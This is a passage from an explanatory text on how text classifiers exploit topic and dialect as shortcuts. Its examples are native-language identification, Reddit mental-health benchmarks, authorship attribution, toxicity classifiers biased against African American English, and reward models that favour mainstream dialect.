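For Swedish, a is the number of times the word occurs in posts by Swedish speakers, A is the total number of words in those posts, and b and B are the same counts for all other posts. The method adds α₀ imaginary words to each group of posts, α of which are the word being scored, so that the score stays finite when the word doesn't appear in one group. The top of the fraction is the difference in log-odds, and the bottom is roughly its uncertainty.

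The score, z, favours words that are both distinctive and common. Suppose Swedish speakers wrote 1 million words and everyone else wrote 9 million, and the method adds 1 million imaginary words with the same mix of vocabulary as the whole collection. If "Stockholm" occurs 500 times in the Swedish speakers' posts and 450 times elsewhere, α is 95 and z is about 28.6. A misspelling that occurs twice in the Swedish speakers' posts and nowhere else has a bigger difference in log-odds (4.0, against 1.7 for "Stockholm"), but its z is only about 1.7 because two occurrences are weak evidence.

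Nearly all the top words in Kumar and colleagues' data were names of places, peoples and politicians. The Finnish list included "Helsinki", "sauna" and "Nokia", and the French list included "Sarkozy" and "Macron". A few words could reflect real writing habits. "Also" was on the German list, perhaps because German has a word with the same spelling, and "imho" was on the Polish list.

They then took the trained classifier as it was and replaced the highest-scoring words in the test posts with a placeholder.

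| Words masked per language | Accuracy on Europe-related forums | Accuracy on other forums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| 20 | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| 50 | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 19.7% |
| 200 | 28.5% | 18.7% |

Changing the first 20 words lowered the classifier's score on the Europe-related forums by almost 20 points, and changing the next 180 lowered it by only about four more. The classifier stayed the same and only its input changed, so its predictions must have depended on those words, which is direct evidence of a shortcut.

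The size of the drop is less certain. The classifier had never seen the placeholder in training, so the placeholder may have caused some of the errors. Masking equally common words with no link to any country would show how many. The smaller drop on the other forums can't serve as that check, because posts there contain fewer of the masked words. The drop could also understate how much the classifier relied on topic, because masking "Sweden" and "Stockholm" leaves the rest of a post about Swedish housing policy intact. These remaining topic cues may explain part of the ten-point gap that remained between the two test sets.

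Native language does leave traces in style. Kumar and colleagues also worked with essays by non-native speakers applying to study in the US, who had 11 native languages and answered one of eight set questions. A simple classifier that used only function words (such as "of" and "the"), sequences of three parts of speech and sentence length scored 55.3% on essays about questions it had seen in training and 50.9% on essays about a question held out of training. Guessing would give 9%. The loss of about four points is much smaller than the 27 points that the LSTM lost when the forums changed. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the essay writers were less fluent than the Reddit users, which makes their native languages easier to detect, and a new essay question is a smaller change than a new set of forums. But they suggest that the LSTM could have used style and relied mostly on an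 easier signal. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network to discard the topical information.

### Mental health labelled by forum

Researchers who want to detect depression from text would ideally start from clinical diagnoses. *Then and Now* (2022) explains that these are expensive to collect and that privacy policies often prevent institutions from sharing them. Many researchers therefore label people as depressed because they say they have a diagnosis, or simply because they post on a forum such as r/depression. Researchers also need "controls", posts by people who presumably don't have the condition, and they often take these from forums about unrelated topics.

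A current example is the collection that Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, offer as a common standard for the field. It brings together four datasets. The one for mental disorders in general has 144,000 posts:

| | Mental-health forums | Control forums |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out test (120,000 posts) | r/ADHD, r/anxiety, r/bipolar, r/depression, r/CPTSD, r/schizophrenia | r/confidence, r/politics, r/bicycletouring, r/sports |
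| External test (24,000 posts) | r/BPD, r/SocialAnxiety, r/offmychest | r/travel, r/geopolitics |

The best classifier reached an F1 of 99.54% on the held-out posts. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are actually positive with the share of positive posts that the classifier flags.) A classifier that only recognised whether a post was about mental health would probably score nearly as well.

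The dataset probably contains very few posts that break the link between label and topic, such as posts about cycling by people with depression or posts about depression by people without it. Hasan and Saquer also removed everyone who had posted on both kinds of forum. This rule sensibly keeps the same person from appearing in both groups, but it excludes people with a disorder who also write about sport or politics.

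The manual check confirmed what the posts were about, but it couldn't confirm which writers were ill. Two annotators read a sample of 1,000 posts, with agreement scores above 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their instructions told them to mark a post as "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, and as "control" if it was about a general topic such as hobbies, politics or sport.

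None of the forums in the external test appeared in training, and the best F1 there, 95.96%, shows that the classifier could handle new disorders and new control topics. However, the test still compares mental-health forums with forums on other subjects, so a classifier that had learned only to spot talk of mental health would pass. The control topics are also not very new, since r/geopolitics and r/travel are closely related to r/politics and r/bicycletouring. The test resembles the "same source" column in the first section's table more than the column with four equal groups.

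For a related dataset with six disorders and a control class, Hasan and Saquer argue that drawing the controls from several subjects prevented topic from acting as a confound. This keeps the classifier from learning that every control post is about sport, but the classifier can still learn that every post outside the control class is about mental health. Their own vocabulary comparison supports this concern. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the disorder forums differed from the controls by about 0.41 on average, and from one another by only 0.18 to 0.23.

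Attributes other than topic also track the label in the general dataset. Posts from the mental-health forums were about one and a half times as long as the control posts and had three times as many pronouns. Only 3% of them contained a link, compared with 26% of the control posts. We would expect these differences between personal stories and discussions of the news, whoever wrote them. If a developer deleted every mention of illness, telling a story about oneself would still predict a disorder in this dataset.

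Two of the suite's datasets take some of their negative posts from forums closer in topic to the positive ones. For suicidal thoughts, the negatives come partly from r/bipolar, r/socialanxiety and r/TrueOffMyChest, where people also describe distress, and the best F1 falls to 93.14%. For bipolar disorder, the negatives include posts from r/depression, yet classifiers reach about 98%. People on r/bipolar probably name their own condition and its medication more often than people on r/depression do, so a closer control forum may only replace a broad topic difference with a narrower one.

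### Do these classifiers work elsewhere?

The obvious test is to try a classifier on text from another source. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, did this across several platforms and found a substantial loss of performance. They also identified confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work. Switching platforms also changes the users, the length of posts and how people were labelled, so the loss alone doesn't show how much of the problem is due to topic.

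*Then and Now* raises a further difficulty with labels based on a disclosed diagnosis. Such a dataset gives one label to everything a person wrote over what may be a long period, although the person's condition can change. Some posts labeled positive will then come from times when the writer was well, and a classifier may learn stable features of the person's writing, such as their interests, more easily than signs of an illness that comes and goes.

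In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) asked whether the source of the labels changes which features are useful for detecting stress in short posts. Human annotators labelled two of the datasets, and the labels for the other two came from automatic signs such as keywords, communities or a self-reported diagnosis. Hassan trained linear classifiers on word fragments, on 154 style features such as punctuation and sentence rhythm, or on both. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for stressed and unstressed posts.

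| Dataset | Labels | Words | Style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Human | 0.634 | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Twitter | Human | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Twitter | Automatic | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.567 |
| Reddit | Automatic | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.658 |

On average, adding word features to style features lowered the score by 0.072 on human labels and raised it by 0.020 on automatic ones. Hassan concludes that automatic labels reward vocabulary shortcuts. The table supports this only for Twitter. On the automatically labelled Reddit posts, which are the nearest match to Hasan and Saquer's data, adding word features lowered the score by 0.023.

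The Twitter result also has problems. Stress keywords were removed from the human-labelled tweets, which would make word features less useful regardless of who labelled the tweets. The classifier that used both sets of features also did worse on those tweets than classifiers that used either set alone, so the way the model combined the features may partly explain the result. The study is better evidence that style carries a signal, because the style classifier kept about 95–99% of its performance on human-labelled posts after Hassan replaced the words with their parts of speech.

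The automatically labelled tweets count as positive if their author had reported a diagnosis, even if the tweet has nothing to do with it. Hassan's best classifier scored 0.567 on these tweets, and always choosing the larger class would score 0.343. Hasan and Saquer used much more powerful networks and a slightly different measure, so the gap between 0.567 and their 99.54% has several causes. One is probably that a forum about depression preselects the posts in which people talk about it. The signs of a disorder are much fainter in the rest of what a person writes.

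### When topic is a legitimate signal

For some purposes, none of this is a fault. A moderator who wants to send posts about self-harm to trained volunteers needs a classifier that detects what posts are about. A person who writes that they want to die should get a response whether or not a clinician would diagnose a disorder. Hasan and Saquer's annotation rules suit this purpose quite well, and the external F1 of 95.96% is a good result for a tool that finds posts about mental illness. In Eisenstein's terms, changing the topic of such a post would change its correct label.

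Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling*, train a classifier to predict a post's topic alongside the writer's condition. They argue that topic is clinically meaningful because people with the same condition face different stresses, such as family conflict or trouble in a relationship. Their 54,412 posts all come from forums where people discuss their troubles, so the classifier can't rely on the easy contrast between posts about depression and posts about travel.

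Even so, their topics and labels overlap. The subreddit is used as the condition label, and "depression" is both the most common condition and the most common topic. One of the five "conditions", r/offmychest, is a place to confide in strangers, not a diagnosis. Their experiments also don't measure how much topic alone helps. The 0.09% improvement they report in classifying conditions came from correcting doubtful topic and emotion labels.

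The argument for using topic is much weaker when a classifier makes claims about people. If someone with depression posts only about bicycles, a classifier that relies on topic will miss them. It will also flag a nurse, a psychology student or a worried parent who writes about depression. Both errors matter if a researcher uses the classifier to estimate how common depression is, or a company uses it to infer the health of its users. Developers invite these uses when they say that a classifier detects depression but it only detects writing about depression.

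A developer can also be more selective about which content a classifier uses. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* describes classifiers that must rely, to varying degrees, on the symptoms in PHQ-9, a questionnaire clinicians use to screen for depression. Across three social media datasets, these classifiers transferred to new data substantially better than a standard BERT classifier. They still use a post's content, which includes symptoms such as poor sleep, but they have less opportunity to use whatever else distinguishes a depression forum from a cycling forum. For screening, that seems a better aim than removing all subject matter.

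### Authors and their usual subjects

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text. Topics help because few people write about the same combination of them. Many people write about trains and many write about Portuguese grammar, but someone who regularly writes about both is easy to identify. Even one topic narrows the list of candidates if only a few dozen people discuss it regularly.

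Wegmann and colleagues found that one person's Reddit posts often come from the same subreddit, so a post's topic can reveal a lot about who wrote it. Consider a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, where a pair is labelled "same author" only when the subreddits match. By their figures, this rule would be right on about 55% of the same-author pairs and 98% of the others, or roughly 77% overall, without using the text of either post. A classifier that can recognise the subreddit from a post's subject could get close to this accuracy. Wegmann and colleagues guard against this by comparing posts from the same conversation.

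Ordinary evaluations of authorship classifiers rarely have such a safeguard. In *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis*, Matsubara, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) tried to identify who wrote product reviews on Rakuten Ichiba, a large Japanese shopping site. With 100 authors and 400 reviews from each, a version of BERT identified the right author 86% of the time. A much simpler classifier, which counted sequences of two or three characters, was right 83% of the time. These sequences capture product names as well as spelling and verb endings. The test reviews were a random share of each author's output, so someone who mostly reviewed pet food in the training set mostly reviewed pet food in the test set too.

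Matsubara and colleagues list dependence on topic among the main causes of the errors, along with stock phrases and very short texts. They hope to apply the method to criminals' posts on dark web forums. If investigators want to link a seller of stolen data to an account on an ordinary forum, the two sets of posts may share no topics, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

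The question matters more with large language models, because they may already have learned who writes about what. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could name the author of a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The most accurate model tested, Claude Fable 5.2, gave the correct username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. The rate was 79% on r/cpp, a C++ forum, and 13% on r/AskAnthropology. It was 69% for people who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the subreddit over a year.

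A model could identify a writer by recognising their style or by knowing who tends to discuss the subject. Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two with Claude Opus 5.5. They used 34 computational linguistics papers that appeared online after the model's training data ended and that an AI-text detector judged to be human-written. In one condition, the model received five keywords about a paper's topic and had to name two researchers who work on the problem, one early in their career and one senior. In another, it received the title and abstract and the same request. Both prompts stated that the question was not who wrote the paper. In the third, the model received the full text, without the authors' names or the bibliography, and had to say who wrote it. Naming any one of the paper's authors counted as a success. A similar experiment used 789 published peer reviews.

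| Text to identify | What the model received | Question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 papers | Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| 34 papers | Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| 34 papers | Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |
| 789 reviews | Title and abstract of the reviewed paper | Who reviewed this? | 2.0% |
| 789 reviews | Full review | Who wrote this? | 28.4% |

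Keywords alone were enough for 4 of the 34 papers, and the full text was enough for 26. With so few papers, both rates are rough, and their 95% intervals run from about 5% to 27% for the keywords and from 60% to 88% for the full text. The difference between them is still too large to be chance.

Desai and colleagues conclude that naming a paper's authors takes the full text and not just its topic. That is a fair summary of the 12%, but the other 64 points do not measure the contribution of style. The questions differ, and a model asked to name people in a field may choose the field's most famous members even if it could guess the authors. The full text also contains much more content than five keywords, including methods, datasets and in-text citations. Authors often cite themselves, and across a larger set of 120 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of those with self-citations and 30%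 of those without. The title and abstract also mix style with content, since the authors wrote them and they describe a specific study, which is narrower than a topic.

The peer reviews are a stricter test in one respect, because the abstract of the paper under review wasn't written by the reviewer and reveals only the subject, not the reviewer's style. From the abstract alone, the model identified the reviewer only 2% of the time. The maximum possible was 87%, because the model gave one name per paper and some papers had several reviewers. Many people are qualified to review a given paper, so knowing the subject leaves too many candidates. A full review adds the reviewer's phrasing, but also their opinions, technical concerns and sometimes references to their own work.

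Desai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 4 Argon, disguise the style of each text while keeping its meaning. Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers, but from 41.2% to about 16% on a set of private peer reviews. If the rewriting worked as intended, the model identifies papers mainly by their content and depends much more on wording for the reviews. Rewriting by a language model probably leaves some stylistic habits in place and changes some content, so this test can't separate the two exactly. A paper's content also includes its particular claims and citations as well as its topic.

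Only the native-language experiment therefore shows that a classifier relied on topic. When Kumar and colleagues removed topical words, the same classifier made more mistakes. Hasan and Saquer's benchmark shows that topic would be enough for a high score, but not whether their classifiers used topic, the personal style of the posts or real signs of illness. For authorship, the keyword test shows that topic is enough for about one paper in eight and almost never for reviewers. The test can't show what Opus 5.5 uses when it has the whole text. To find that out, a researcher would have to separate authors from topics, as in the topic confusion task, where authors exchange topics between training and test.

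## What happens when the label is about what is said and style stands in for it?

A classifier can also rely on style when the label is about meaning. Developers build toxicity classifiers to flag posts that insult, threaten or demean people, so the label concerns what a post says. But if annotators marked posts in one dialect as toxic more often than posts in another, a classifier can score well by detecting the dialect. It will then flag harmless posts by people who use that dialect.

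The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. It is common among Black Americans, although many don't use it in every setting, and some people of other backgrounds use it too. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%.

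### Dialect and toxicity labels

To see whether such errors start in the training data, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate-speech classifiers. Crowd workers had labeled the 24,783 tweets in the smaller collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the 99,996 tweets in the larger one as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated the probability that each tweet was in AAE, using an earlier model trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data.

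This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations with the hate-speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14). Individual words explained little of these correlations. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations held up. The exception was "hateful", whose correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing one slur that many Black speakers use among themselves in a friendly sense.

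They then trained a network on each collection and compared its errors on held-out tweets in AAE and in white-aligned English, the variety the dialect model associates with white users.

| Training collection | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Called "offensive", though annotators chose another label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | Called "abusive", though annotators chose another label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
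| Smaller | Called harmless, though annotators chose another label | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger | Called harmless, though annotators chose another label | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers thus erred towards calling AAE tweets offensive and white-aligned tweets inoffensive. Comparing accuracy alone would have hidden this. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, probably because so many of the AAE tweets in that collection were labelled offensive that calling nearly all of them offensive was usually correct.

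Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The first assigned an average probability of 20.0% to "offensive" for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. The second assigned 10.8% and 7.4% to "abusive". On tweets grouped by dialect instead of race, the gaps were wider, at 38.7% against 18.5% for the first classifier and 24.6% against 11.4% for the second. We would expect wider gaps if the classifiers react to dialect, since Black authors also write many tweets in other varieties of English. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the gaps are evidence of bias only if tweets in AAE are no more toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state. The error rates in the table don't require this assumption, but they depend on the annotators' labels, which may be wrong.

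### What annotators knew and what they believed

Sap and colleagues also had crowd workers re-rate 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third group saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends the worker |
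|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Only the drop from 26.9% to 23.2% was small enough to be chance. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the differences must come from the annotators or their instructions. Workers in the second and third sets also read that certain words are usually harmless in AAE, so some of the drop may come from that hint rather than from knowing the dialect. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators an author's dialect or race can reinforce their biases instead of correcting them.

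In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. They asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and complete several questionnaires, including a scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on that scale rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (r = −0.57) and posts in AAE as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

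The paper's abstract mentions both effects of racist beliefs together, but they differ greatly in size. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and in the first study no belief or identity predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. Prejudice among annotators is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the link between AAE and toxicity labels. Black and white annotators also gave AAE posts similar ratings, although the first study had only about 80 Black participants and could have missed a modest difference. So a developer can't assume that hiring more Black annotators would fix the labels.

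### Skewed samples and biased labels

A correlation between African American English (AAE) and toxicity labels can arise from a skewed sample or from biased labels, and the two faults need different remedies. In a skewed sample, every label is correct, but the collector has gathered too many toxic tweets in AAE. With biased labels, annotators have marked harmless AAE tweets as toxic.

Suppose a collector gathers 1,000 tweets in AAE and 1,000 in white-aligned English, and 200 in each dialect are toxic. The annotators label all the white-aligned tweets correctly. They also recognise the 200 toxic AAE tweets, but they mark another 200 AAE tweets as toxic because these contain "ass", which the annotators mistake for an insult. The training set then has 400 tweets labelled toxic in AAE and 200 in white-aligned English.

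A developer who notices this can reduce the weight of the "toxic" AAE tweets until they make up 20% of the total AAE weight, as in the other dialect. Dialect then no longer predicts the label. But half of the "toxic" AAE tweets are still harmless, and harmless tweets containing "ass" are still labeled "toxic", so a classifier that fits these labels will keep flagging them.

Reweighting works much better on a skewed sample. If the collector had searched for slurs and found 600 toxic and 400 harmless AAE tweets, all correctly labeled, reducing the weight of the toxic ones would undo the skew. The classifier would still have 400 examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

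Biased labels are also harder to notice, because the same annotators usually label the test set. If they labeled a harmless tweet containing "ass" as toxic, a classifier that correctly calls it harmless is marked wrong. Worst-group accuracy doesn't help, since it counts the tweet in the group "toxic, AAE". Finding these errors requires new labels from people who understand the dialect.

The tweets that Sap and colleagues studied probably have both a skewed sample and biased labels. The smaller collection started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, and 77% of its tweets were labeled "offensive", which suggests the sample is skewed. In the rating experiment, the ratings changed while the tweets stayed the same, so the labels are probably biased too.

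### Debiasing the classifier or correcting the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the larger collection to compare remedies for the two faults. They dropped the spam, merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic label, and trained RoBERTa on the result.

One debiasing method trains the classifier together with a small model that sees only each tweet's estimated dialect. Training combines the two predictions, so the classifier gains little by learning what dialect already predicts, and the developer discards the small model afterwards. Other methods train on only a third of the tweets. For example, the developer may keep the tweets that a classifier finds hardest to learn, on the theory that a shortcut solves the easy ones. (Zhou and colleagues left out adversarial training, which Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020),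 in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had used to make a classifier ignore dialect.)

To correct the labels instead, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet and its translation into another dialect should have the same label. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets with a toxic label into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This altered 954 of 8,260 labels (12%). Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and on average agreed with 84% of them.

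The table shows how often each classifier flagged AAE tweets that annotators had marked as harmless, its F1 on the toxic label, and how often it flagged tweets by authors whose race was known.

| Training | False positives, AAE | F1 | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 16.8% | 92.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| With dialect-only model | 16.1% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
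| Random third | 16.7% | 92.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 91.9% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Correcting the labels worked best, but the improvement was modest. That classifier still flagged African American authors 1.5 times as often as white authors, compared with 1.7 times after ordinary training. The classifier trained on the hardest third of the examples made fewer false positives on African American English, but the ratio rose slightly, to 1.8.

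The hardest third also bears on the argument about weights. The correlation between AAE and toxicity was 0.29 in that subset, compared with 0.41 in the original data and 0.35 after relabelling. If the correlation alone caused the false positives on AAE, training on the hardest third should have produced fewer of them than training on the corrected labels, but it produced more. This is what we would expect if some of the remaining labels were wrong.

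The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the right labels, because changing any 954 AAE labels from toxic to non-toxic would probably make a classifier flag fewer AAE tweets. A run with randomly chosen AAE tweets would separate the two effects. The translations may also have changed more than dialect, since GPT-3 tended to remove swear words. On the other hand, the test set kept its original labels, so part of the small loss in F1 may come from correct predictions that were scored as errors. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using it in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training. They recommend human translations and annotators who know the dialect.

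### Identity terms

Topic can mislead a toxicity classifier as well. Abusive posts often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat words like "gay", "Muslim" and "black" as evidence of abuse. It may then flag a comment like "I'm a gay man and this song got me through school".

Researchers often study this problem with CivilComments, a collection of about two million comments posted on news sites through a commenting platform of that name, which closed in 2017. Jigsaw had crowd workers rate the comments for toxicity and, for about 450,000 of them, mark which identities they mention. Experiments commonly use eight of these identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Researchers can use the annotations to measure, for instance, how often a classifier flags harmless comments that mention Muslims. CivilComments has therefore become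 a standard test of worst-group accuracy, and the results belong with the discussion of reweighting.

Commercial moderation services make the same kind of error. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five of them in 2024 on CivilComments and three other datasets. On 50,000 comments from CivilComments, half of them toxic, Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones. Perspective flagged only 3.3% of the harmless comments but missed 20.9% of the toxic ones. The two most accurate services, Perspective and Amazon's, separated toxic from harmless comments least well when the comments were about Black or LGBTQ people. They scored 85–87% for these groups and 94–95% for women, on a scale where 50% is chance. In the most extreme result, from another dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish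 people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

These figures depend on the datasets' labels being right. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also took neutral sentences, swapped the name of one group for another, and compared the scores. This test needs no toxicity labels, because the two scores should be equal. They concluded from their experiments that the services often rely on group names to predict hate speech.

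Swapping group names is a fair test only if the sentence is neutral. The same sneer may be hate speech when aimed at an ethnic group but merely rude when aimed at a football club's fans. Here the group's name is necessary but not sufficient for the label, in Joshi and colleagues' terms, and a classifier that ignored it would miss the difference.

Identity terms are probably more of a sampling problem than dialect is. Few annotators would mark the comment about the song as toxic, so the labels may be mostly right and harmless comments that mention the group too rare. If so, methods that select or reweight examples should help more with identity terms than with dialect. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on tweets that named minority groups from 10.2% to 6.3%. The drop for AAE was proportionally smaller, from 16.8% to 13.7%. This is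 weak support, however, because only 602 of the test tweets named a minority group.

### Moderation systems in 2026

Many newer moderation systems are language models that developers have trained to judge whether a text is harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three of these, along with an older kind of classifier and a list of offensive words, in 11 languages. They used sentences that other researchers had written to separate wording from meaning. Some are harmless but look hateful, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". Others express hatred without slurs, swear words or open insults. The English results were:

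| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The language models missed much less implicit hate, but they still flagged between a quarter and three fifths of the harmless sentences. These rates would be lower on ordinary posts, since the sentences are deliberately difficult. The test is somewhat unfair to the three language models, because their developers built them to screen conversations with chatbots. The study's three authors all have ties to a company that develops moderation systems, including some of the kind they recommend, and they disclose this.

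Sabadin and colleagues list dialect, identity terms and annotators' perspectives as separate faults, but they didn't test any system on AAE and relied on older studies of that dialect, including the two by Sap and colleagues. More recent evidence concerns a different task, sentiment classification. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open language models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, gave different sentiment labels to the AAE and mainstream versions of the same text in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of these differences may come from translations that changed the meaning, and a difference in sentiment labels needn't lead to a difference in toxicity labels. Still, the result gives no reason to think that larger models have solved the problem.

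### Reward models: style and the quality of an answer

A label can also concern merit, as it does in the training of chatbots. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers, and they train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. In the usual set-up, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

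$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Ordinary training fits the reward model's scores for the two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the annotators' choices, whatever the reasons for those choices. If the better answers also tend to be longer, more confident or more neatly formatted, the reward model can predict the choices partly from those attributes, and the chatbot will learn to produce more of them.

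Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, cite earlier findings that reward models can favour long answers and penalise expressions of uncertainty. Their own experiments measure the effect of dialect while keeping the substance as constant as possible. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from the reward-model benchmark RewardBench. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using fixed rules for grammar (such as dropping "is") and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAE speakers had checked these rules in earlier studies. Seventeen reward models then scored the original and AAE versions.

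All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. (Cohen's d expresses an average difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The models also picked the better answer less often on AAE, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

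The results were different for 2,365 pairs in which people had written both the AAE text and its mainstream version. Nine models scored the AAE text higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference, with d ranging from −0.65 to 0.34 across the models. Mire and colleagues attribute this partly to the material, which was mostly social media posts without a prompt, unlike the text reward models usually score.

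The models may also have scored the machine translations lower for reasons other than dialect. AAE speakers rated the naturalness of Mire and colleagues' translation method at only 3.01 out of 5, and one translated answer contains the word "uploat" for "upload". A reward model may penalise apparent typing errors like this one. Adding an equal number of ordinary misspellings to the mainstream answers would test this. Human translations can also differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the instructions for one well-known set of paired tweets asked translators to change formality as well as dialect. Those tweets probably make up most of the human-written pairs here. The range from 0.44 to 1.03 is therefore best read as the effect of this translation method, and it may overstate the effect of natural AAE.

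Some of the reward models' preferences may be correct. People often want headings, numbered steps and a confident tone, and an answer that is easier to follow is better. Even for dialect, users' wishes aren't obvious. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours mainstream answers may match what some of these users want, but this can't justify the drop in accuracy, since nobody wants worse judgements because of how they phrase a question.

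To test whether a reward model favors formatting only where it is useful, a researcher could write four versions of each answer: correct and plain, correct and formatted, wrong and plain, and wrong and formatted. The questions should include some where formatting helps, such as how to assemble a bookcase, and some where it doesn't, such as the year a treaty was signed. If the model gives formatted answers a higher score only on the first kind, its preference is probably reasonable. If it gives the same bonus to a one-line answer in bullet points, or ranks a formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one, it is using formatting as a shortcut.

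The researcher would also need a measure of quality other than people's stated preferences. Annotators may choose a formatted answer because it looks careful, just as they may call a tweet offensive because of its dialect, and the reward model would then learn from biased labels. A better measure is how well people do the task after reading each version, such as how quickly and accurately they assemble the bookcase.

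## Why does training settle on the correlated attribute, and do larger models avoid it?

The classifiers in the last two sections relied on attributes that their builders didn't mean them to use. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on data like the training set, and the most accurate classifier for such data often uses the correlated attribute. A better optimiser or a larger network therefore won't necessarily remove this reliance. A short calculation shows how much the most accurate classifier relies on the attribute.

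### The best classifier for the source

In the 1,000 forum posts, the topic predicts the right label 90% of the time. Suppose that three style cues, such as whether the writer uses contractions, slang and full sentences, each predict it 75% of the time. Assume also that the topic and the three cues vary independently among posts with the same label.

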